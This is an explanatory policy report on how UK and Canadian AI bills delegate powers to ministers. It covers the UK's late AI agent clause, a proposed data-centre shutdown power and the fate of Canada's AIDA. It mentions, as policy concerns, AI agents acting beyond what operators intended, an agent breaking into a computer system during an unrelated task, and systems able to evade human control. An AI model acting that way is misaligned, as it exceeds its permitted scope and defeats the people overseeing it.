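Elle Smith criticised the clause in an opinion piece two days before peers voted on it, and was particularly worried about who might fall within it. If an energy company uses an AI model, Smith argued, the model's developer could come within the bill as a "critical supplier", wherever in the world it is based. A regulator would first have to designate the developer, and could do so only if an incident affecting the developer's systems could disrupt essential or digital services badly enough to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. A developer would probably not come within the bill because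 an energy company used its chatbot to summarise meetings, but might if the company used its AI system to help balance the grid.

The power over foreign companies was also less new than Smith suggested. The bill as introduced already allowed regulations to cover people "whether or not established in the UK" if they carry on essential activities here or make supplies on which those activities depend. The October clause matters more because it adds to the government's powers over such companies, especially powers to inspect and test the models themselves.

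Smith also cited a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. This is a fair warning that rules can delay a country's access to good models. But the UK had no general AI statute at the time, so the 7% figure can't show how much this clause would add to the delays.

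A reader of the AI agent clause should also check whether the bill's penalty cap applies to it. Clause 32 caps penalties at £17 million or 10% of turnover, but DSIT's memorandum explains this as a limit on regulations under clause 29(1). If the cap does not cover the AI agent clause, the reader should ask the minister what the maximum penalty is.

### A shutdown power with its terms defined

In June 2026, four months before the government's clause, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a different AI power for the same bill. It would have allowed regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order data centres, or AI systems they run, to be shut down in an emergency. Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs sponsored it. *Alex Sobel's amendment* (UK Parliament, 2026) defines "AI system" as a machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs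 such as predictions, content or decisions, or how to influence a physical or virtual environment.

This definition is wide enough to cover a spam filter, which infers from an email whether to block it. But a second definition narrows the power a lot. There is an "AI security or operational emergency" only if the minister has reasonable grounds to believe that something has compromised a relevant computer system, that an AI system caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the result is a catastrophic risk. Under the clause, a catastrophic risk must carry a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security capabilities, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

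An MP who thought this definition too strict or too loose could have proposed changes to it, such as dropping national security from the list or adding damage to the financial system. The government's clause had no definition to amend, so she would have had to write one from scratch.

Sobel's clause also had gaps. Under the strike-out test, only the minister and public bodies would have been left with duties. The minister would have had to publish guidance and report to Parliament every six months on the causes of AI emergencies, and public bodies would have had to have regard to the guidance. Data centre operators would have had no duties until regulations specified what equipment to install and which exercises to run. Failing to comply with those regulations would have been a criminal offence, but the clause contained no maximum penalty, which the Lords delegated powers committee expects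 to see in a bill. The clause also didn't mention parliamentary procedure. Presumably the rules for clause 29(1) would have applied, which require a vote on only some regulations.

However, its text set out checks on the use of the power. The minister would have had to lay a report before Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown and take all reasonable steps to get both houses to debate it. An operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the minister's requirements or award compensation.

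The comparison is a little unfair to the government, because turning off a data centre is far more drastic than inspecting one and so needs tighter wording. Still, it shows that drafters could define the central terms of an AI power in mid-2026, as Sobel did without the support of a government department.

The Commons completed the bill's main stages on 16 June without adding Sobel's clause. That day, MPs rejected another new clause, which would have required a strategy on reliance on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The idea behind Sobel's clause returned in the autumn, when peers were calling for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, according to Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026).

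### The government's case for the clause

Ministers defend the AI agent clause as narrow. They say that consultation will come before any regulations and that Parliament will have to vote to approve each measure.

The claim that the clause is narrow is hard to judge because its width depends on definitions nobody has written yet. There are reasons to expect restraint. The subject is narrower than AI in general, the government's stated interest is in cyber security incidents, and a minister who used the widest definitions would face awkward questions in both houses. But the text itself could have done more to limit the power. Narayan's September statement had already described both ideas in ordinary language: a system that decides for itself how to complete a task over hours or days, and actions beyond what the operators intended. These descriptions are some way from legal definitions, but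 a drafter could have started from them.

Clause 24(3) of the same bill lets ministers add activities to the regime, but only activities essential to the economy or daily life. The government could have put a similar test in the AI agent clause and still left the details to regulations. If the power covered only agents that could seriously disrupt essential services, ministers could update the definition as the technology changed, and a court could intervene if they went beyond that limit.

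Consultation can tell ministers things about AI systems that companies know and officials do not, but how much it protects people depends on who is asked and for how long. For the powers in clause 24, the bill requires ministers to consult "such persons as the Secretary of State considers appropriate", so a minister could lawfully consult only a handful of large firms. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a stronger requirement in September. His amendment, in the House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), would have required an open public consultation before ministers made regulations under clause 24 or the main regulation-making chapter. The consultation would have had to last at least eight weeks, unless the minister published reasons for a shorter one. Before the rules took effect, the government would also have had to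 explain how it had taken the responses into account.

The government's strongest assurance is that members will vote on each measure, although they will not be able to amend the definitions at that point.

The NIS Regulations show what can happen when ministers have no power to update rules. The government made them in 2018 under the European Communities Act 1972, and when the repeal of that Act took effect, it lost the means to extend them to new kinds of company. DSIT partly blames this for the state of the UK's cyber defences. Its memorandum cites a 2024 ransomware attack on an NHS supplier, which led to more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and elective procedures being postponed. Nobody can say how many of those postponements would have been avoided under updated rules. Still, the eight years between the 2018 regulations and this bill's final stages show how long it can take to change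 a technical law, and they make a strong case for some power to revise rules on AI agents.

### Seven days from tabling to agreement

The AI agent clause appeared when the bill had been before Parliament for 341 days, and it moved quickly from then on. The House of Commons had finished its main stages 125 days earlier, so no MP had examined the clause line by line in committee. Lords committee sittings had begun on 1 September.

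| Date in 2026 | Stage | Days since tabling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 October | Government tables the clause | 0 |
| 26 October | Lords agree to it at report stage | 7 |
| 2 November | Lords third reading | 14 |
| 24 November | Commons considers the Lords amendments | 36 |

Peers therefore had a week to read the clause, take advice and draft changes. They had slightly longer with the supplier amendments, which the government tabled eight days before the start of committee stage, when peers can question a bill in detail. After report stage, the next opportunity for changes was third reading, when the Lords normally accepts only amendments that tidy up a bill or carry out a minister's promise.

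Smith predicted that the debate on 26 October would probably be the only real chance to scrutinise the clause in either house. MPs got another chance 29 days later, when the Commons considered the Lords amendments. The Commons can accept, reject or amend what the Lords has added, but it considers all the amendments together, so a single clause may get little time.

The government had some excuse for the timing, since the incidents that prompted the clause came to light over the summer, after the bill had left the Commons. But the minister had described the problem to MPs on 7 September. Publishing a draft clause in mid-September would have given peers and companies almost six weeks with it instead of one. One peer, Clement-Jones, had already proposed his own clause by 4 September, on standards, inspection and enforcement powers for the AI Security Institute.

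The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee published its 7th Report 90 days before the government tabled the clause, too early to scrutinise it. At least two of the report's recommendations concerned powers to amend the Act, in clause 37(7) on the code of practice and clause 40(5) on the minister's reports. Clement-Jones responded with amendments to delete both powers. He labelled them probing amendments, which peers use to make a minister explain a provision and do not usually press to a vote.

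The committee advised on how ministers might alter a code's procedure and the contents of a report, but a power to inspect and penalise AI developers came three months too late for it to consider. The committee does not seem to have published a further report on the AI agent clause before peers agreed to it, and would have had only a week to do so.

The House of Lords Constitution Committee reported on 1 July, also well before the clause existed. The publications listed under its *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) inquiry include no later report, but they do include three letters between the committee's chair, Lord Strathclyde, and the minister in charge of the bill in the Lords, Baroness Lloyd of Effra. The minister's reply to the July report appeared on 20 October, one day after the government tabled the clause. Lord Strathclyde wrote back two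 days later, and the minister answered on 30 October, after the Lords had agreed to the clause. Even if the committee had raised the clause in these letters, peers would not have had the answer before they voted.

A member with a week to scrutinise a late clause like this one can reasonably ask for a supplementary memorandum on any new power, since the supplier amendments came with one dated the same day. The member can then quote the department's stated limits to the minister in debate and ask what the widest lawful definition would cover. If the minister's answer is narrower than the text, the member can use its wording for an amendment.

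Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described the bill on 28 November as still progressing through Parliament. A bill at this stage can receive Royal Assent within days of the two houses agreeing on the text, so anyone relying on the AI agent clause should check its final wording on Parliament's website and the date when a minister brings it into force.

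## Deciding whether a matter can be left for later

Striking out the powers in a bill shows which matters the bill does not settle. A committee then has to decide which of them Parliament can reasonably leave to ministers. The Lords committees and successive governments have argued about this for years. Both accept that technical detail can wait, but they disagree about what counts as detail and whether an unfinished policy justifies asking for a power.

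### The case for settling policy in the Act

Two Lords committees made this case at length in 2021, the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee in *Government by Diktat* and the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee in *Democracy Denied?*. *Democracy Denied?* described skeleton legislation as "an exceptional shift in power from Parliament to the executive".

The Hansard Society lists proposals from the delegated powers committee and the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee. Both wanted ministers to admit when a bill or clause was skeletal, and both wanted Parliament to examine the regulations more closely than usual. The delegated powers committee also asked for longer gaps between the stages of such bills. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee wanted the Speakers of the two houses to help decide which bills counted as skeletal, and wanted ministers to consult before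 using the powers and tell Parliament what they had done with the responses.

The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The Legislative Process* (2018) reached a similar view. According to Local Government Lawyer, it was especially critical of powers to create criminal offences and to establish public bodies. An AI bill could easily contain both. The New Law Journal's *Delegated powers under scrutiny* reported that the committee also concluded that governments decided whether to include a power mainly by asking whether Parliament would accept it, and called this "disturbing".

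If departments decide this way, each framework bill that passes makes the next one easier to propose. The Hansard Society calls this a "ratchet" effect. A committee that accepts a weak justification in an AI bill because the subject is urgent may see the same justification later in a bill on another subject.

### The case for leaving matters open

Ministers reply that the detail has to wait for consultation and keep up with the technology. A similar argument was clearly right for some past bills. In 2018 the government needed a lorry permit system ready for the day the UK left the EU, but it was still negotiating with the EU over how cross-border haulage would work. The Lords delegated powers committee called the bill to create the permit system "wholly skeletal", but the Hansard Society thinks this was unavoidable. In 2021 the head of the office that drafts government bills defended an earlier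 devolution bill as "probably the only possible solution". Ministers were agreeing powers with each local area separately, so the bill could not set them out in advance.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) makes a fuller case for deferring decisions on AI than most ministers have. The institute, a think tank, brought together people from industry, universities and civil society to advise on the AI bill that the government was then drafting. They argued that an Act should largely leave capability thresholds, requirements, terms of access to models, evaluation metrics and reporting formats for competent, well-funded authorities to set later, because researchers had not yet worked out how to test advanced models well.

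The group also warned against copying companies' existing promises into an Act. Sixteen companies had made voluntary safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, including to define intolerable levels of risk, and the group thought some of these would be hard to turn into law. It did not want the government to rush, and it wanted the bill to define its key terms.

Most of this is compatible with the Lords committees' position. The main exception is the word "requirements", since a bill that leaves out what companies have to do is a framework bill.

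A blunter argument for wide powers is that Parliament is too slow. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Rijo (2026) notes in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that no bill had appeared more than two years later. A minister might argue that if bills are this rare, the one that passes should allow for everything that could come up before the next.

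But Parliament did not cause this delay, since ministers never introduced the bill. When the government wanted a clause on AI agents in October 2026, the Lords agreed to it in seven days. Wide powers would mostly spare ministers from finding room for a second bill. That is a real benefit, but Parliament would lose the chance to amend.

### Separating changing facts from policy choices

The argument from speed is much stronger for some parts of an AI law than for others. One test is whether a change in technology would require rewriting a rule even if the law's aims stayed the same. If so, there is a good case for letting ministers update it.

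A compute threshold applies extra duties to models whose training took more than a stated amount of calculation. The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and it lets the European Commission change the number. If developers learn to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing, dangerous models will fall below the threshold even though the law is still meant to cover them. By contrast, no new model could by itself make a maximum fine of 10% of turnover too high or too low.

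| Matter | Would new technology alone make the rule out of date? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute threshold | Yes | Developers find ways to train capable models with less computing |
| Technical standard for safety tests | Yes | Testing methods are immature, and new models can do things that old tests miss |
| List of high-risk uses | Partly | New uses appear, but dropping an existing one is usually a choice |
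| Who bears the duty | Rarely | Supply chains change, but a duty on whoever can best prevent the harm would still apply |
| What harm counts | Rarely | New tools mostly cause familiar harms, such as injury, fraud and discrimination |
| Maximum penalty | No | Inflation erodes a fixed sum, but technology does not |
| Who enforces the law | No | The government can reorganise its departments, but a new model does not require it to |

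The Tony Blair Institute's paper illustrates the difference. In September 2024 it concluded that the most advanced AI systems posed limited cyber and national security risks, which did not justify restrictive regulation. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a Commons committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November alone than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). An Act based on the 2024 assessment would have looked badly out of date within about two years.

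The contributors also proposed that the first duties should fall on well-resourced developers and exempt small ones. This proposal has aged better. Some members might now reject it, perhaps because cheap models that anyone can download have spread, but they would be disagreeing about how much risk justifies a burden on small firms, which Parliament could have debated as well in 2024 as in 2026.

Data protection law is some evidence that Parliament can settle such choices without revisiting them every year. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that the UK kept after Brexit, dates from 2016, six years before ChatGPT. It sets out who bears the duties, what rights people have and how large fines can be. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces it in the UK, described it to the Joint Committee on Human Rights as principles-based and technology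 neutral. His office can apply it anywhere in the AI supply chain that uses personal data, from model training to a health app on a phone.

However, people can be unsure what broad rules mean even when those rules are in force. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for clearer law on automated decisions, for which the GDPR already has safeguards, and for stronger protection against their misuse. The committee does not accept that a "human in the loop" is enough to make human involvement meaningful. Some of this may need new legislation, but a regulator could explain much of it in guidance.

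Policy choices sometimes need to change. The case for keeping them in an Act is that changing who pays or which harms the law tolerates is a political decision that members should be able to amend.

### Where the line blurs

The definition of an AI system is the hardest case because it depends on both the technology and a policy choice. The Joint Committee on Human Rights noted in its September report that the meaning of "artificial intelligence" has changed over time and now ranges from email spam filters to powerful tools for scientific discovery. It distinguished systems that perform one task from generative systems that can do many, and said developers now build both into agents that act with some independence. A definition written around single-task systems could easily have missed chatbots, and one written around chatbots could have missed agents.

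There is a good reason to let ministers update the definition of AI, but the definition also decides who has to obey the law. Whether an AI Act should cover a small firm's spam filter is a question about burdens on business, which engineers have no special authority to answer.

Thresholds raise a similar problem. The Tony Blair Institute's contributors wanted the bill to define terms such as "frontier AI", which they admitted was poorly defined, and regulators to set thresholds. In practice, the threshold may serve as the definition. If an Act imposed duties on developers of models "above the prescribed threshold", a minister could exempt most developers by raising the number from 10^25 to 10^27 operations. The regulations would look the same whether the minister did this because smaller models had proved harmless or because the industry had lobbied for it.

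A power to amend a list of uses has the same ambiguity. A minister might add AI tutoring because schools had started to buy it, or remove tenant screening because landlords complained about the cost. A committee can ask ministers why they expect to change the rule, then confine the power to that reason.

Scientific uncertainty gives a minister reason to defer some matters but not others. *AI safety*, a briefing for the House of Commons Library (Rough, 2026), records continuing disagreements over what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Better evidence could settle much of the argument about likelihood and remedies, but not how much risk the public should have to bear in return for the benefits.

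### How much flexibility two committees want

The Joint Committee on Human Rights made 20 formal recommendations on 14 September 2026 that settled most of the choices framework bills leave open. Its AI Bill would classify systems by risk, require approval before anyone provides or deploys a high-risk system, place duties on everyone in the supply chain according to their role and the seriousness of the risk, and create a single independent regulator. Beyond this, the committee preferred to put broad principles in the Act and the detail in codes of practice, which a regulator could update faster than Parliament can pass a law, as Rijo explains.

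The committee's proposed bans show how one rule can involve both a choice and a changing fact. The committee would prohibit AI systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade effective human control. The Act would make that large choice. Testers would then determine whether a particular model can evade control, using methods that would improve without any change to the Act.

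The committee wants a public consultation on exactly which practices to ban. If the government consults before it introduces the bill, members can debate and amend the list, but if it consults afterwards, ministers will choose what to ban.

The codes of practice could also cause disagreement between committees, because the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee would probably want Parliament to have some control over them. Any such control would remove some of the speed that made codes attractive. The delay would be reasonable for a code that determines which companies must seek approval, but much less so for one that explains how to format a test report.

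In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that regulation will have to become more flexible to keep pace with technological change. It also insisted that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with "Government, accountable to Parliament", informed by researchers and industry. This rules out leaving those decisions to AI companies but does not settle whether they belong in an Act. A minister could arguably satisfy the committee by setting the acceptable level of risk in regulations and answering questions about it in the Commons, but the Lords committees would probably object that this level is central to the policy.

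The committee's list of ten gaps in UK safeguards gives a better idea of how much could go into an Act now. Several provisions would look much the same whatever the next generation of models can do: a duty to report incidents, a power to stop the release of a model, a right of access for government testers, rules on liability and protection for whistleblowers. Risk thresholds and the evidence that a company must produce before release depend more on testing methods that are still developing, but the Act could still impose the duty to produce evidence and leave the form of that evidence to regulations.

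The committee also suggested a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. This is flexible in another way, because companies have to adapt to new risks without waiting for ministers to make rules. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 put a similar duty on employers in Britain, who must protect their workers so far as is reasonably practicable, including from machines invented since. But companies may not know what the duty requires until a regulator or a court tells them, and for AI there is little established practice to go by.

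### Questions for a committee

A committee can put four questions to the minister about each power, in this order:

1. Is the policy settled?
2. If not, why not?
3. What would be lost by leaving the matter to a later bill?
4. Could the government publish draft regulations with this bill?

Asking what the first regulations would contain usually shows whether the policy is settled. Burnham's evidence on 30 November is a good case for practising this. He set out four principles as the start of a conversation: human control of AI at every level, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent verification of how developers manage risks, and a focus on AI for good.

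If the government introduced a bill soon afterwards, its policy on incidents would be nearly complete. Burnham said that developers should report them rapidly, so the bill would only need to define an incident, set a deadline and say who receives the reports. The policy on verification would be much less complete, because Burnham's suggestion that independent experts might work inside the AI labs leaves open who would choose and pay them and what would happen if they found a problem. The committee should expect to see the incident duty in the bill and should question the minister closely about verification.

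When a policy is not settled, the committee needs to know whether the cause is outside the government's control. EU negotiations held up the haulage rules, and immature testing methods are a similar obstacle to a detailed safety standard. The government can, however, resolve a disagreement between two departments or start a consultation that nobody has begun. A government legislating before November 2027 could fairly say that some of its rules must wait for the G20 agreement that Burnham wants, but it would not need to wait for that agreement to choose a regulator or set the maximum fine.

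Ministers sometimes assert that a matter is unsuitable for an Act, as they did with the Strikes (Minimum Service Levels) Bill, which left the required levels of service to regulations. The Lords delegated powers committee replied that Parliament "is not allergic to matters of detail", particularly on something as important as the right to strike.

AI ministers' strongest argument is that waiting could do harm. Burnham quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. Many people who want AI legislation would also accept a flawed bill rather than have none. Holmes (2026), in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, complains that the current approach, which the government presents as flexible, leaves its core principles voluntary and gives some people no clear way to challenge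 a decision. One supporter of statutory principles told the Lords "We know what to do" in the 4 June debate recorded by Parallel Parliament.

That remark supports acting quickly, but it weakens the case for a framework bill, since people who already know what to do can put it in the bill. The committee should also ask when the regulations would take effect, since the power protects nobody before then, and compare that with when a second bill could pass. If ministers expect to consult for 18 months before making regulations, waiting for a second bill might lose very little time.

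The Tony Blair Institute's contributors suggested starting with a narrow bill and publishing a timetable for the rest. But the second bill may never come, as the promise in the 2024 King's Speech shows. A committee that doubts the timetable could accept a power now for matters where delay would be dangerous and refuse it for the others.

Draft regulations help members scrutinise whatever a bill leaves to ministers. One of the Hansard Society's conditions for an acceptable framework bill is that it comes with draft regulations or some other indication of how ministers will use a power. Members can test a draft against real cases, find out which firms it would cover and propose amendments to the bill in response. The minister can later make different regulations, so a draft cannot replace limits in the Act.

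Asking for a draft also puts useful pressure on the department. If officials cannot produce one, the policy is probably less developed than the minister has suggested, and the committee can ask instead for worked examples of the widest and narrowest uses of the power. If they can produce a complete draft, the committee should ask why the text is not in the bill. If the department expects to revise the test methods next year, that is a good reason to leave the methods out of the bill, but it does not explain why the names of the companies that must run the tests are also left out.

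## How Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act fared

Of the three governments, only Canada's has put a general AI bill before parliament. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), introduced on 16 June 2022, left its most important question, which AI systems it covered, to later regulations. The government defended that choice for more than a year and then partly reversed it, but the bill did not become law.

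AIDA was the third part of Bill C-27. The first two parts would have rewritten Canada's privacy law for businesses and set up a tribunal to hear appeals against the Privacy Commissioner's decisions. Both had appeared in an earlier bill, C-11, which lapsed when Parliament dissolved in August 2021. The AI part was new and surprised many people. The law professor Teresa Scassa (2023) notes in *Regulating AI in Canada* that the government had not consulted the public about it. Six months before the bill was introduced, the prime minister's instructions to the industry minister had mentioned AI only in connection with standards, research and international coordination.

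### What the bill fixed and what it left open

The bill defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria "established in regulations", but no such regulations existed. In the second reading debate, reproduced on openparliament.ca, the Green MP Elizabeth May called this a tautology and asked, "When will we know what the bill means?"

The same problem affected most of Part 1, which regulated businesses. The table combines the section-by-section review in *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), written for the Library of Parliament, with Scassa's list of the powers to make regulations.

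| Sections of AIDA | What the bill fixed | What it left to regulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5, "high-impact system" | Only the term | All the criteria |
| 5, "biased output" | Unjustified adverse treatment on a ground in the Canadian Human Rights Act | What counts as a justification |
| 6, anonymised data | A duty to have measures for anonymising and managing data | What the measures must be |
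| 7 to 9, risk | Duties to assess whether a system is high-impact, reduce its risks and monitor the results | How to do each of these |
| 10 and 11, openness | Duties to keep records and publish a plain-language description | Form, timing and extra contents |
| 12, incidents | A duty to tell the minister about material harm as soon as feasible | What counts as material harm |
| 13 to 18, ministerial orders | Powers to demand records, order audits and fixes, and stop a dangerous high-impact system | Auditors' qualifications |
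| 29, administrative penalties | Their purpose, which is compliance rather than punishment | Which breaches count, the amounts, the procedure and any appeals |
| 30, regulatory offences | Fines of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Most of the content of the duties behind them |
| 38 to 40, general offences | Three crimes, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of revenue and prison terms of just under five years | Nothing |

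Part 1 of AIDA was framework legislation, and hardly anything in it would work without the rule-making powers. Nothing would define which systems were high-impact, so the duties on risk would apply to no one, and the minister could not use the power to stop a dangerous system. Part 2, a short set of general offences, was complete without those powers. It made it a crime to build AI with personal information known to come from an offence, to recklessly release a system that then caused serious harm, or to use one to defraud the public.

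The drafters had settled many of the penalties before the duties. An MP could have told a company that a breach might cost 3% of its worldwide revenue, but not whether the rules applied to it. The bill capped the fines that a court could impose on companies, but not administrative penalties, which a regulator can impose without a trial.

The bill was much more definite about who would enforce it. The industry minister, whose department promotes the Canadian AI industry, would make some of the regulations, investigate companies and issue orders. The minister could appoint an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner to help, but the commissioner would be a senior official in the same department, with only the powers the minister chose to delegate.

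### The government's defence

In March 2023, nine months after introducing the bill, the government published a long explanation of it, *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*. The document gives three reasons for defining high-impact systems in regulations. Regulations could identify the systems precisely, match foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act, and change as the technology advanced. The government also argued that the minister should direct both enforcement and policy at first, because early decisions about individual companies would also shape policy.

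The document also describes much of the policy missing from the bill. It lists factors for deciding whether a system is high-impact, including the severity of possible harm, the scale of use, whether people can realistically opt out, and whether another law already deals with the risk. It names four kinds of system that interested the government: those that screen people for jobs or services, biometric systems, systems that influence behaviour at scale, and systems critical to health and safety. Because these details were not in the bill, they would not have bound a minister.

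The timetable for the first regulations was:

- six months of consultation
- twelve months to draft the regulations
- three months of consultation on the draft
- three months before they took effect

AIDA would have had no practical effect on most companies for at least two years after it passed. The first consultation was to cover which types of system should count as high-impact, a question MPs would already have voted to delegate.

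The bill was before Parliament for almost 31 months, long enough for the government to complete all 24 months of this work. Officials might reasonably have hesitated to draft detailed regulations under a bill that MPs could still change. But the six months of consultation did not require an Act, and consulting first would have let members debate a definition.

### What the critics objected to

Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman, who had set out his objections in an earlier blog post, replied in *AIDA companion document overview and questions* (2023) that the government's document did not answer the fundamental criticisms. He argued that the bill's definition of "harm" had no minimum threshold, so ministers could regulate anything from dangerous robots to a robot vacuum cleaner that might break a flower pot, and that its definition of an AI system was wide enough to cover basic cruise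 control.

The objection is sound by the standard of the Lords delegated powers committee, which judges a power by what any future government could do with it, even though no minister was likely to regulate vacuum cleaners this way. Sookman also showed that a law can delegate a lot and still give ministers direction. The Canada Consumer Product Safety Act had more than 35 sets of regulations under it, but the Act itself defines the "danger to human health or safety" that they address, and AIDA had no equivalent.

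He thought elected members should decide how far rules on AI-generated content, for example, may restrict free speech. He also noted that the public might get only 60 days to comment on draft regulations, with far less influence than it has when a committee examines a bill. He did not claim that the bill was necessarily unconstitutional, since Canada's Supreme Court accepts very broad delegation.

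Scassa mainly criticised the government's use of the word "agile" in the bill's preamble. She took agile regulation to mean that a regulator experiments, measures the results and adapts, perhaps by running trials in which companies test products under supervision. AIDA created no independent regulator to do this and only moved the rules out of the Act, which she did not consider agile in any meaningful way.

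She also warned that the government might never make the regulations. Canada passed an anti-spam law in 2010 that included a right for individuals to sue, and 12 years later that right was still not in effect. She concluded that the government should scrap AIDA and consult properly.

Liauw and Krishnamurthy (2023), writing for CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, preferred to amend the bill. Their paper, *Planned Obsolescence*, recommended that AIDA define "high-impact", cover the federal government's own use of AI and establish an independent regulator. Their proposed definition, systems with "a high or substantial impact on the rights of Canadians", would have left a company almost as uncertain as before. Their suggestion that Parliament move the government's published factors into the Act was more useful, because it would have given courts and members criteria to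 hold a minister to.

Their discussion of the regulator drew on an August 2022 article by Mardi Witzel for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, advises governments to keep regulators at arm's length and not to give them competing goals. A minister who had to both promote AI companies and order them to withdraw products would have had competing goals.

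### The amendments of November 2023

The industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told the Commons industry committee on 26 September 2023 that the government would consider changes. His department supplied the full text of the AIDA amendments on 28 November (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023). In the covering letter, Champagne wrote that stakeholders and parliamentarians had most consistently asked for more clarity.

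The amendments replaced the empty definition of "high-impact" with a schedule of seven classes of use:

- decisions about employment, including hiring, pay and dismissal
- decisions about whether to provide services to a person, at what price and in what order
- biometric identification without consent, and biometric assessment of behaviour or state of mind
- moderating and ranking content on online platforms
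- health care and emergency services, except medical devices that other law already covers
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them
- assistance to police in their law enforcement work

Cabinet could add, change or delete classes by regulation, a Henry VIII power. It first had to consider the risk of harm to people and society, how severe and widespread the harm might be, the circumstances of those affected and whether another law already dealt with the use. Members and courts could test a decision against these factors, but the factors did not determine the result. Cabinet could have considered them all and still deleted the class on policing.

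The amendments also divided the duties among the companies that supply a model, sell a system and operate it. They added rules for general-purpose systems, such as chatbots, and several duties that would have made sense without regulations. An operator would have had to tell people that they were talking to an AI system if they could reasonably think it was a person. If a system had caused serious harm, or its safeguards were not preventing the risk of such harm, the operator would have had to stop the system until better safeguards were in place. By the strike-out test, the amended bill was much fuller than the one ministers had introduced.

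The government moved partway towards an independent regulator. The Commissioner would have gained powers to enter premises, test systems and order audits. The minister could have requested an audit, but the Commissioner would have had to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no reasonable grounds. However, the Commissioner would have remained an official chosen by the minister, who would have kept the power to shut systems down.

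Much still depended on regulations. Companies would have had to take "all measures prescribed by regulation", a phrase that could cover almost anything, and systems already on the market would not have had to comply with the new duties until a date set by regulation. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023), a line-by-line comparison of the two versions, shows that the clause on administrative penalties did not change, so those penalties still had no maximum. Cabinet also kept its power to decide what justified treating people differently on grounds such as race or disability, a policy choice with no obvious connection to changing technology.

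One committee witness, whose evidence is on openparliament.ca, called the new definition a very significant step in the right direction but wanted the schedule to list dangerous capabilities as well as uses. This was a good criticism, because an AI agent that breaks into a computer system while doing an unrelated task fits none of the seven classes, though the duties on general-purpose systems might have covered it. The schedule suited the concerns of 2023, mainly bias in decisions about people, so some power to update it would have been necessary.

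### The committee's work and the end of the bill

The House sent Bill C-27 to the industry committee on 24 April 2023, ten months after its introduction. At an early meeting, a member objected that the government had described its planned changes to the privacy part only in general terms, though the committee was about to hear witnesses at more than 15 meetings. The member said the government was in effect saying "Trust us" and that witnesses could comment only on the published text (openparliament.ca).

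The committee had the text of the AIDA amendments for 78 days before it finished hearing witnesses on 14 February 2024. According to Mondaq's *Bill C-27 timeline of developments*, members examined the bill clause by clause from 8 April to 29 May and paused until September.

They resumed after the summer but made little progress. At the 136th meeting of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, the chair, Joël Lightbound, remarked that members had asked the attending officials few questions at recent meetings. At the same meeting, according to openparliament.ca, the government MP Ryan Turnbull said that the committee had "reached an impasse" over the privacy tribunal. AIDA came after the tribunal in the bill, in clause 39 of 40, so members apparently never voted on the AI amendments.

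On 21 November the committee confirmed that its study would stay paused until 2025. The Governor General prorogued Parliament on 6 January, which ended the session, and all committee studies lapsed, according to the House of Commons' *Committee Members of the past session* (2025).

### How far the framework design was to blame

The committee stopped at the privacy tribunal, so even a perfectly drafted AI part would have been stuck behind it. The framework design therefore did not directly cause AIDA's failure. Bill C-11, which contained the privacy reforms without any AI provisions, also failed. Matt Hatfield of the digital rights group OpenMedia told The Wire Report, in *Four cyber bills dead as Parliament prorogued* (2025), that this was the second Parliament in a row to fail to pass such a law. The article attributes the standstill to partisan wrangling in committee. The online harms bill,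 C-63, lapsed on the same day.

AIDA's design probably delayed the bill and reduced support for it. More than 17 months passed between AIDA's introduction and the first text that named the systems it covered. Fasken's *Bill C-27 federal government to propose further amendments to federal privacy reform* (2023) notes that the government planned more extensive changes to AIDA than to the privacy part, and suggests that this was partly because AIDA left so many key details to regulations. Critics also spent much of that period arguing about whether Parliament should pass the bill at all rather than about its contents.

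The bill's framework design is hard to separate from the lack of consultation. If the government had consulted before June 2022, it could probably have written something like the seven classes into the original bill, since most of them resemble examples it published only nine months later. The framework form let ministers introduce the bill before doing that work, so Scassa's criticism of the process and Sookman's criticism of the text were largely about the same decision.

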